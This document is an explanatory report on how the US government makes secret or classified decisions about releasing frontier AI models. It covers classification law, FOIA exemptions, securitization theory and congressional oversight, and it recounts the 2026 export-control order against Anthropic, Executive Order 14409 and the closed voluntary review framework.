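# Secrecy and Classified Channels in State Decisions about Advanced AI

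## What does it mean for a state to decide about AI in secret?

Governments increasingly treat advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of national security, and they make some of their decisions about it out of public view. A state decides in secret when people outside a small group of officials cannot learn what it decided, what rule it applied, or what evidence it used. The law sometimes requires this secrecy, but often officials simply choose it.

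Five kinds of decision are at stake, most of them about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time:

- Whether a company may release a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos and Fable models, as the law firm Mayer Brown explained in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).
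- Who gets a model early. Under the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), officials and developers can together pick "trusted partners" to use a model before its general release. A power company on the list could repair its software before attackers have the same tool.
- What soldiers and spies may do with it. The law professor Ashley Deeks (2023), in *Who's Tackling Classified AI?*, asked whether the CIA should be willing to use deepfakes, meaning fabricated video or audio, to affect foreign elections.
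- Whether the state builds its own. A president could direct a national laboratory to train a frontier model, alone or with companies.
- Whether to slow down or stop. A government could order companies to halt a training run, or agree with a rival state that both will hold off.

### How classification works

Classification is the most formal kind of official secrecy. The executive branch marks information as harmful to national security if disclosed, and only approved people may then see it. In the United States, the rules come from *Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009.

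An official must meet four conditions to classify information. The official must hold "original classification authority", the power to declare information secret in the first place. The government must own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. The information must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons, intelligence methods, system vulnerabilities, and scientific or technological matters related to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do.

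Because of the ownership condition, the order does not clearly cover information about a dangerous ability that a company discovers in its own model at its own expense. But if a government agency tests the same model, the agency can classify its own results.

Officials choose a classification level based on how much they expect disclosure to harm national security. Information is Confidential if they expect "damage", Secret if they expect "serious damage", and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". If they have significant doubt about which level applies, they should choose the lower one. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify the information at all, they should leave it unclassified.

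The power to classify begins with the president and vice president and passes down in writing through agency heads. Agencies reported 1,661 such delegations for fiscal year 2024, 694 of them for Top Secret, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The office is part of the National Archives and supervises the classification system. Many more people apply markings second-hand when they copy or summarise a secret and carry its marking into the new document, often by following a written guide. That year the office's inspectors examined nine guides from three agencies and found fault with eight. Three guides lacked specific reasons for classifying or left too much of the decision to the reader. The sample is small, but one of the agencies was the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic its order.

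Officials are not allowed to classify information to hide lawbreaking or error, to spare anyone embarrassment, or to restrain competition. Outsiders have trouble telling whether officials follow this rule, because the best evidence is usually the classified document itself. People who already have lawful access to the information can challenge its classification, and an interagency panel hears their appeals.

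To see classified information, a person needs a security clearance, not just high rank. A clearance is a government finding that the person may be trusted with classified information up to a stated level. Investigators look into the applicant's background, other officials judge the results, and automated checks continue afterwards, according to *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", which means that their current work requires that particular information.

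Need to know is the requirement that most limits who sees classified information. The trade site ClearanceJobs, using Department of War figures, put the number of people eligible for access at about 5.5 million in early fiscal 2026, with between 2.2 and 2.4 million in posts that use it. Knowledge of a decision about an AI model could be limited to a dozen of them. For information under exceptional threat, a handful of senior officials, such as the secretary of defense and the director of national intelligence, can set up a special access programme, which adds conditions for access and keeps the number of readers small. In extreme cases, an agency head may limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director alone.

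### Why the executive controls the system

Nearly all of this rests on presidential orders. Franklin Roosevelt issued a 1940 order on military secrets under a specific statute, and later presidents have also claimed authority from the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court remarked, in a passage that did not decide the case, that the president's power over such information comes from the role of commander in chief and does not depend on a grant from Congress. The Court has also suggested that Congress could write its own classification procedures, and Congress did create Restricted Data, a category that makes nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it exists. The Court has never directly ruled on how far Congress could go.

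Presidents have used that uncertainty. A 2017 law required the executive to give Congress 30 days' notice before setting up a new special access programme. President Trump signed it, but said in a signing statement that he expected to give notice in most situations and would treat the requirement consistently with his constitutional authority.

Congress has a procedure for releasing secrets over a president's objection. Either chamber's intelligence committee can vote to disclose, and the full chamber can decide if the president formally objects. As of early 2023, the House appeared to have invoked its version once, for a 2018 memorandum on surveillance, and President Trump declassified the memorandum before the chamber had to vote. In practice, the executive branch largely decides who may read the papers behind its own national security decisions.

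### Keeping a decision quiet without classifying it

Officials can withhold an unclassified paper from the public or share it only on certain conditions. The Obama administration gave two Senate committees a Justice Department paper on the lawfulness of killing US citizens who were senior Al-Qaeda leaders, on condition that the senators keep it confidential. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, found the condition hard to understand as a national security measure and easier to understand as a way to manage controversy. Agencies must also safeguard some unclassified material, such as business secrets and investigative files, which is known as "controlled unclassified information".

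A state can also decide in secret by sending a directive to a single company. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was an "is-informed letter", which tells one firm that it now needs an export licence. The government did not publish the letter. The public learned of it because Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling the models (Just Security, *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, 2026). Reuters then obtained a copy, according to Kim (*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, 2026).

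Executive privilege is the president's claimed right to withhold internal communications from Congress and the courts, chiefly so that advisers can speak frankly. Presidents also decline to share papers out of habit. The Obama administration refused to give Congress the directive that set the terms for a study of the nuclear arsenal's future size. In 1992, Congress's auditors had already found that none of the relevant committees regularly received copies of national security directives.

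Developers who let the government examine a model under Executive Order 14409 can protect commercially confidential information through nondisclosure and intellectual-property terms. Companies have ordinary reasons to want these terms, since rivals would gain from seeing how an unreleased model performs, but the terms also keep that information from the public.

### What the public can ask for

The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 (FOIA) lets anyone request records from a federal agency and requires the agency to release them unless an exemption applies. It does not cover Congress, the courts or private companies. Four of its nine exemptions are most relevant to AI.

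Exemption 1 of the Freedom of Information Act covers information that agencies have properly classified under a presidential order. In 1973 the Supreme Court held that judges had to accept the executive's own decision to classify. Congress responded by adding the word "properly" to the statute and giving judges the power to decide for themselves whether information was properly classified.

Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. For example, a 1959 law lets the National Security Agency (NSA) withhold information about its functions and activities. The NSA is the electronic intelligence agency that assesses AI models' hacking ability, and the law lets it refuse requests about its AI work even when the records are unclassified.

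Exemption 4 of the Freedom of Information Act protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from others, which would cover much of what a developer hands over about a model. Exemption 5 protects internal memoranda, including advice officials exchange before a decision, so that officials can argue candidly. A report on a frontier model might contain classified test methods, a company's design details and a recommendation to the president, and an agency could withhold each part on a different ground.

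Executive Order 13526 further allows agencies to classify a record after someone has requested it, if a senior official takes personal charge of the decision. Agencies may also refuse to confirm or deny that they have a record if its existence is itself classified.

### Method, rule and existence

That refusal and a blacked-out page hide different things. Secrecy can cover the technical method behind a decision, the rule officials applied, or the fact that they made a decision at all.

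The case for secrecy is strongest when an agency is testing for a dangerous ability, such as whether a model can break into computer networks. The method includes the prompts, the target systems and any working attacks that the model produced. Publishing these could help criminals carry out attacks, and developers who knew the questions could train a model to look harmless on the test.

The rule is the threshold at which the government steps in. People subject to a rule ordinarily get to read it, and hidden rules have a poor record. The Brennan Center's *The New Era of Secret Law* opens with a Justice Department memorandum, revealed by *The Washington Post* in 2004, which concluded that laws against torture did not bind officials interrogating suspected terrorists. The law review article *Secret Law* (2018) argues that hidden law gravely threatens accountability and liberty but serves practical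 security purposes, and that some instances are close to harmless. For AI, an agency can sometimes publish the rule while keeping the test method secret. It could announce that it will act on any model able to take over a well-defended network unaided, for example, without revealing the test network. Under Executive Order 14409, officials classify the benchmarking process, which also sets the threshold. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that the NSA makes its finding "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

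Koopman could at least complain, because the benchmark's existence is public. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), the legal scholar David Pozen argued that government secrets differ in how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is shallow when members of the public know that officials are withholding a particular item. It is deep when a small group of similarly placed officials also conceals the fact that it is concealing anything. Pozen treats these as the ends of a continuum.

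Depth matters because outsiders can respond to a shallow secret by suing, lobbying, holding a hearing or requesting records. Unredacted's *What Is Deep Secrecy* (2010) points out that people can't request a record unless they suspect it exists. Pozen proposes that governments disclose in general terms that a secret exists, without its specifics. The Anthropic order became shallow within hours, partly because two products in public use stopped working. An order to hold back a model that no one outside the company had heard of would cause no such visible disruption.

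### Who can check a secret decision

Five institutions usually oversee the executive, and each needs a way to get secret information. Legislators can question officials, change the law or cut off money. Rep. Liccardo's letter to the commerce secretary, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), raised questions about the order to Anthropic six days after it was issued. Classified matters are harder for legislators to oversee. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026), a House member can have at most two personal aides with security clearances, and neither is allowed access to "sensitive compartmented information", the category that covers much intelligence. A member who reads a technical file on an AI model may have nobody in the office to discuss it with.

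Courts can strike down an unlawful decision, but only if someone knows enough to sue, and judges have traditionally been reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. Inspectors general within agencies can examine classified programmes, and a 2010 law required them to assess how their agencies classify information. Auditors can test whether the secrecy system works. When GAO checked 305 statistics that officials used in 2024 to oversee the security clearance process, it found 63 percent inaccurate or incomplete. Journalists depend on people willing to talk, and they have often been the first to reveal a secret rule.

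All of these checks need someone outside the deciding group to look at what that group relied on, which may be impossible with AI. Officials could keep a defensive tool from a hospital, or use a model in combat, based on a test that no independent scientist has seen or can repeat. The consequences could reach everyone, but only the few people who had already acted on the test would be able to notice a mistake in it.

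## Why would treating AI as a security matter move decisions to the executive?

Governments make many rules in public. A department publishes a proposal, companies and campaigners argue about it, legislators hold hearings, and a court may make the final decision. Officials handle national security less openly, and they can start treating an issue as a security matter without any change in the law. Political scientists call this shift securitization.

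### Declaring a threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains its steps. An influential person, usually an official, tells an audience that something threatens the survival of the state, or of something else worth protecting. If the audience accepts the claim, officials can justify emergency measures outside the normal rules of politics. If the audience rejects it, the speaker has made only a "securitizing move".

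Audiences don't necessarily respond to the size of a danger. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism, yet since 2001 governments have used terrorism to justify large-scale surveillance and the suspension of civil rights. The theory concerns how people come to treat AI as a security issue. The claims that persuade them may still be true, and someone who accepts the theory can also believe that AI is very dangerous.

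The review article *‘Securitization’ revisited* acknowledges that the theory is vague about who the audience is and how to tell whether it has agreed. The article discusses Britain's decision to invade Iraq in 2003, when Tony Blair failed to persuade the public but won the vote in Parliament. The audience can be even smaller for a decision about an AI model. The US Commerce Department used existing powers for its June 2026 order to Anthropic, so it didn't have to persuade Congress or the public first.

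### What researchers have found about AI

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) is the most direct application to US policy. It codes 25 texts by government bodies, technical organisations and news outlets, and distinguishes "threat" language, which names an adversary and calls for urgent, exceptional action, from "risk" language, which describes more diffuse future harms and calls for precautions. Drawing on earlier scholarship, it lists secrecy among the measures that threat language justifies.

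Security bodies tended to discuss AI in terms of threats, while civilian departments tended to discuss it in terms of risks. For example, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created, with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Militarisation accounted for 10.67 percent of the codes applied to the commission's report and 1.60 percent of those applied to the order, while regulation accounted for 3.34 percent and 20.32 percent. But a national security commission was likely to write about adversaries anyway, and the study measured the language used, not who made the decisions.

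*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) maps which words appear together in US, EU and Chinese policy documents from 2023 to 2025. In the US documents, "safety" appeared most distinctively alongside the engineering terms "robustness" and "reliability", and Guo and Zhang concluded that the United States mainly treated AI as a set of risks to manage within a market. On this evidence, security language had not come to dominate published US policy by 2025, though classified policy could have looked different.

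The material in both studies predates the events of June 2026. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, read Executive Order 14409 and the Anthropic order as the clearest signs yet of securitization. In *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, RUSI accepts that frontier AI partly deserves the security attention it attracts, but is more concerned that a few people now decide who may use the models, on terms others can't see.

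### How the decision moves

Security agencies usually have the best information about the threat. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of artificial general intelligence, notes that they can also classify information, restrict who takes part in a programme and shape the public account of it. The audience may therefore have to judge a claim using evidence controlled by the people making it.

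Treating an AI system as a security matter often changes which rules apply to it. The EU's AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and US presidents have governed such uses through separate memoranda, including one in 2024 and the later NSPM-11. If officials can place a system in the exempt category, they may avoid the reporting duties and appeal rights that come with civilian rules.

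Judges already tend to defer to the executive on national security, and they also rely on the government to describe its own technology. Ashley Deeks gives an example in the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book *The Double Black Box* (2025). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence misunderstood how some NSA surveillance tools worked and misdescribed them to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises that surveillance.

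Congress sends secret work to committees that can handle secrets, but their members may know little about the subject. Of the 535 members of the Congress that sat from 2009 to 2011, two had ever worked in an intelligence agency, according to Amy Zegart's *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*. The House also limited how long members could serve on its intelligence committee, so they left as they were becoming useful. The committees have few staff, and War on the Rocks reports that only some of them are allowed to see a given NSA activity. A legislator who has spent years on technology policy could be shut out of a decision about an AI model while a colleague with no background in computing receives the briefing. Until recently, though, Congress had little AI knowledge to lose. Deeks judged it "woefully undereducated" on the subject before mid-2023.

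Quick decisions favour people who already have access. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order to Anthropic three days after the company launched Fable 5, and Rep. Liccardo asked questions only afterwards. Officials who have a weekend to decide will consult colleagues with clearances and a need to know rather than wait for investigators to clear an outside expert, even if that expert understands the model better.

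### One release decision, two agencies

Suppose a company wants to release a model that can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs power grids. The government could give the decision to a civilian regulator that follows ordinary public procedures, or to an intelligence agency that works through a classified channel.

| Step | Civilian regulator | Intelligence agency |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the threshold | The regulator publishes a draft. Anyone can object, including a power company that thinks it too lax. | Officials write a classified threshold. Only cleared people with a need to know can object. |
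| Testing the model | The regulator keeps working attacks confidential but publishes its general method. The company can dispute the results. | Agency staff run the test. The company can dispute only what the agency shows it. |
| Deciding | The regulator publishes its decision and reasons, so the company, its customers and Congress all know. | The agency tells the company. Others learn of the decision if someone announces or leaks it. |
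| Appealing | The company can ask a court to overturn an arbitrary decision. Customers and rivals can support or oppose it. | The company can sue but may not see the evidence, and the judge will probably defer. Customers may not know there is anything to appeal. |
| Finding a mistake | Outside researchers can compare the threshold with what released models actually do. | Agency staff, an inspector general or a cleared legislator has to notice. |

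Parts of a civilian approach to AI already exist. In 2023 the Commerce Department asked the public how it should regulate AI, as Deeks described at the time. Under published articles of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers, evaluate their models and bring in independent experts. RUSI contrasts those powers with the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409. Dangerous products don't automatically need secret handling. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that Biden's 2023 order made developers of the largest models report on their training and tests, much as drug and aircraft makers must report to their regulators.

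The civilian procedure is slower, which matters if a company plans to release a model next week. A regulator might need emergency powers to hold the model back before hearing objections. It would also have to keep some test evidence secret, though critics could still argue about the published rule.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Legislators can't watch every agency all the time, and McCubbins and Schwartz argued in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984) that they don't need to. The paper describes a choice between "police patrols" and "fire alarms". On patrol, Congress looks for trouble itself, for instance by examining a sample of an agency's work. With fire alarms, it sets up rules that help citizens, interest groups and journalists complain, and steps in when they do. Congress prefers alarms because other people do most of the searching and members get credit for fixing a problem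 that somebody already cares about.

Secrecy makes the alarms much less useful, because outsiders can't complain about something they can't see. Bob Graham, a former chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Grossman and Simon (2008) that intelligence is a "black box" that lacks the journalists, interest groups and academics who watch the rest of government. In *And Congress Shall Know the Truth*, they concluded that Congress has to rely on leaks and insiders instead. Their main example is the NSA's warrantless monitoring of international calls and emails, which came under wide scrutiny in Congress only after *The New York Times* revealed it in 2005.

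Legislators who do learn a secret have trouble using it because they cannot release the documents or hold a press conference about them. These limits affect the minority party most, since it cannot issue subpoenas by itself and normally relies on public pressure to get answers.

Congress could compensate with more routine oversight, but it has had little reason to, because voters rarely reward members for work they can't discuss. The House Intelligence Committee held 23 hearings in 2005, counting secret ones, while the Foreign Affairs Committee held 104. Zegart concedes that hearings are an imperfect measure of oversight, since a phone call from a committee or the prospect of a hearing can change what an agency does. She also told the political scientist Henry Farrell that "Congress is on its own" on intelligence, while outside groups help it fill gaps in its knowledge on other subjects.

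More people could raise the alarm about a secret AI decision than about a typical spying programme, because frontier models have paying customers and their developers employ lobbyists and lawyers. Anthropic, for example, raised the alarm about the June 2026 order. But a company may prefer to keep quiet if secrecy helps it. RUSI notes that giving the government early access can help a developer win contracts, and that a firm already in trouble with Washington has little power to refuse. A company is therefore more likely to raise the alarm about an order that hurts it than about a private arrangement that suits both it and the officials.

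### The double black box

Deeks uses the phrase "double black box" for another problem that arises when secretive agencies use AI themselves. Outsiders can't see how the agency makes its decisions, and the agency relies on AI systems whose answers their users, and often their programmers, can't explain. In Just Security, Deeks gave the example of the Defense Department using computer vision to pick out threatening activity, and potentially targets, from thousands of hours of drone footage.

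If an AI system that looks for targets in footage flagged the wrong building and the military bombed it, a congressional investigator would first have to learn about the strike and get access to the classified file. The file might show that an analyst trusted the system's score, but not what in the footage produced that score. The investigator would also have to work out whether to blame the analyst, the commander who approved the strike or the contractor that trained the system. Outsiders couldn't demand the contractor's records under the Freedom of Information Act.

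The second box affects insiders too. Government lawyers may not be able to trace what data a contractor used, or whether someone obtained it illegally. Engineers gain influence because they choose which outcomes a system should favour, even if they have no training in law or policy. Deeks quotes staff of the National Security Commission on AI, who interviewed officials from several departments and found that many "freely admit they do not understand basic AI concepts". This could leave few people in an agency who understand a system well enough to object to it.

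Investigators can sometimes check an AI system more easily than a person, because they can run it again on the same footage and measure how often it is wrong, but they can't replay an official's judgment. However, the agency controls their access to the system. Deeks's argument also applies more to agencies that use AI than to officials who decide whether a company may release it. In a release decision, the developer can run its own tests and dispute the government's, at least in private.

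Deeks thinks outsiders that have something the agencies need, such as allies and technology companies, could provide a partial check on them. Companies that try may be penalized for it. Anthropic and the Defense Department had a dispute over using Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government then designated the company a "supply chain risk".

### Is executive control unavoidable?

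The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued in *The Executive Unbound* (2010) that the executive is largely unbound by law, at least in emergencies. The University of Chicago Magazine summarised their case as being that only the executive has the speed and resources to respond. *Binding the Executive (by Law or by Politics)*, Huq's 2012 review of the book, recalls the 2008 financial crisis. The day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, the insurer AIG disclosed enormous losses, and the Federal Reserve responded with an $85 billion emergency loan in return for 79.9 percent of the company. A legislature would struggle to act that quickly, and a sudden jump in what AI models can do might call for similar speed.

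Posner and Vermeule also doubt that statutes restrain presidents much. They think the War Powers Act of 1973, Congress's attempt to limit the president's use of force, has no practical effect. But they don't think presidents can do whatever they like, and in *The Executive Unbound, Trump ed*, Posner objected to readers who took their book that way. According to Law & Liberty, the book describes the executive as "more constrained than ever before" in some ways, by politics and public opinion, because a president who loses the public's trust can no longer govern.

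Critics have questioned both halves of the argument. *A review of The Executive Unbound*, in the Claremont Review of Books, argues that judges and interest groups have used administrative law to constrain agencies a great deal. The Mises Institute, a libertarian think tank, questioned whether public opinion is a sufficient check, because even if voters can spot a leader who only pretends to serve the public good, they may not stop one who sincerely tries to serve it but holds badly mistaken beliefs.

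For AI, the bigger difficulty is that political restraint depends on the public knowing what the executive has done. After the Anthropic order became public, foreign customers complained and reporters asked questions. President Trump met AI company leaders at the G7 summit that month and then said that Anthropic was no longer a national security threat. Posner and Vermeule could fairly count this as politics working faster than a lawsuit would have. But outsiders couldn't have reacted if the company had kept the order quiet, and voters can't judge whether a classified threshold is sensible. If Posner and Vermeule are right that law restrains presidents only weakly, secrecy weakens the political restraint they think works better.

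### When security brings legislatures in

Talk of a threat can also get legislators' attention. Congress created the National Security Commission on AI because it saw AI as a security matter. In 2024 another body that advises Congress, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. But legislators can also respond to a threat by giving the executive more power, sometimes on bad information. Deeks cites the 1964 Gulf of Tonkin incident, when the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two US destroyers and Congress gave President Johnson sweeping authority to use force.

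The 1970s provide a more encouraging example. Congress had mostly trusted the intelligence agencies to regulate themselves, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence*. Press reports then revealed that the CIA had spied on Americans inside the United States, and Congress set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977. Legislators did pay more attention to security, but they did so because journalists had exposed a scandal about the agencies.

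### Companies kept secrets first

AI companies were already making many of these decisions in private, so the executive doesn't always take them from a legislature or an open regulator. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages and shared it with selected partners, because it worried that people would use the technology for disinformation. Companies have since set up their own restricted access for cybersecurity researchers, some of whom told RUSI that they didn't understand what kind of access they had. Officials who take over such a decision may be replacing company executives who also had no duty to explain themselves to the public. The officials at least work for an elected president, and inspectors general can investigate them.

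State secrecy is harder to break than company secrecy, though, because the government can prosecute people who leak classified information, while a company can sue an employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement. The 2024 memorandum told security agencies to use private AI models, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that the government might classify training data and legally require companies to keep their algorithms secret. A developer might then need the government's permission to explain its model to the public.

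## Which decisions about releasing AI models has the United States made behind closed doors?

In May 2026, the US government's main office for testing frontier models was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian office within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Companies let CAISI examine their models before release, and on 5 May the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about testing. But CAISI published some findings, including security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

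The White House had also begun to influence releases informally that spring. Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems by itself, and Anthropic had shared it with 50 organisations so that they could repair their own software. When the company planned to add another 70, the White House objected. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, officials cited national security and questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing Mythos users and the government.

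### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a test and a procedure for using it.

The test is a "classified benchmarking process" that measures a model's advanced cyber capabilities. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, develop the process and use it to determine when a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order assigns that decision to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

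Readers disagree about what that sentence means. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), the policy researcher Merve Hickok takes it to mean that the director makes the final decision on each model, which is the usual reading. Senator Ted Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) instead describes the director as deciding when to share assessments with developers and researchers, which the order allows "as appropriate".

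Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners that will get the model early. Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so the public could wait longer, though news reports often describe the period as ending with public release. An earlier plan would have allowed a 90-day review, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

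The last clause of Section 3 states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting of new models. This gives developers only limited reassurance, because the order also leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact. The order gives no one a right to enforce its terms in court either, so a developer that thinks the NSA misjudged its model can't base an appeal on it.

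### The instruction to CAISI

A week after Trump signed the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies, though some officials thought the order had given CAISI's existing work to a new group. A White House spokeswoman told the *Journal* that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

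Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June. He welcomed the NSA's expertise but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that outside researchers build on the findings and that the DeepSeek reports had helped businesses avoid unsafe models.

CAISI still made some of its work public. NIST lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, and a later NIST news item concerns GLM-5.3, which came out in August. Both models are Chinese, and anyone can download their weights (the numbers that make a trained model work), so CAISI could test them without a confidential agreement with their developer. The instruction to stop publishing may have covered only models that American companies share with CAISI, or officials may have dropped it altogether.

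### The order to Anthropic

On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, sent Anthropic the letter requiring a licence for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for records about the government's AI programmes. The restriction covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, and Fortune (2026) reported that it included Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic cut off all its customers, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

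The administration used the government's existing export-control authority against a single developer within ten days of disclaiming any new licensing system for AI models. Protect Democracy notes that BIS had never before used this authority to control access to a model. The executive order's clause disclaiming mandatory licensing did not prevent this, because it limits only what section 3 of the order authorises.

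Anthropic wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, according to a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). Another company, Legion LegalTech, sued the United States on 23 June, and Protect Democracy's filing cites the company's complaint when describing the order.

An undisclosed group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first. BIS then lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government had worked with Anthropic to strengthen security before the models came back.

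### The limited release of GPT-5.6

In late June, OpenAI agreed, at the government's request and without any public order, to distribute its next models only to partners that officials had vetted. GPT-5.6 debuted on 9 July, after what Forlini describes as close work with the government. On 21 July, Google announced that it had also given officials early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

Outsiders could argue about the Anthropic order because they knew which legal power the government had used. They had less to challenge in OpenAI's case because the government had made a request, the company had agreed, and no agency had issued a formal decision that a customer could ask a court to review.

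Some people in the industry were alarmed anyway. "This is how you crash the U.S. AI market," said Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, argued that AI had advanced quickly because laboratories kept trying to overtake one another. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) quotes both men and cites two security evaluations that found Chinese systems had caught up with the best US models on cybersecurity. If those evaluations are right, holding back an American model protects fewer people than it would if American companies had a clear lead. It could still give hospitals and power companies time to use the model to repair their systems.

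### GOLD EAGLE

Executive Order 14409 also required the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, verify the flaws participants found, and help distribute fixes. The administration announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline.

A clearinghouse like this has good reason to keep unrepaired flaws secret, since attackers could exploit them. But according to Protect Democracy, the administration also did not disclose the participating companies, the terms they had accepted, or the programme's legal authority.

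GOLD EAGLE relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies liability and disclosure protections when they share threat information. The law lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress then extended it for short periods, most recently to 30 September 2026. A senior official told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Congress therefore had some control over the programme's future, although the public debated renewal without seeing the programme's terms. Funding was also uncertain, as the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for a clearinghouse in fiscal 2027.

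### The August framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the White House would "broadcast them to everyone".

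White House staff went through the framework with invited companies the next day. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended, according to Forlini. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that Google also attended. Companies that were not invited did not learn the framework's contents. It was also unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment to Axios, and the United Kingdom did not respond, according to *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026).

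People briefed on the meetings described some of the terms to reporters for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- Open models, whose weights anyone can download, are exempt.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Employees have limited access, which Protect Democracy takes to mean the developer's own employees.
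- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, so no single office controls it.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This would make the tests more realistic but leave developers less time to fix problems before the planned release.

The reported definition is narrower than the order's. Section 3 of the order bases coverage on cyber capability and does not distinguish between open and closed models. Under the framework, however, an open model could be as good at hacking as a covered one and still avoid review. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer pointed out in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary American process was never likely to cover Chinese open models. But American companies release open models too, and officials told the industry that they were considering adding them, according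 to Mitchell.

A Semafor columnist doubted that the government was hiding much, because its process was still at an early stage. The exemption for open models and the undefined terms support that view. But companies were already delaying products and restricting customers at the government's request, so even rough rules mattered to people who weren't part of the discussions.

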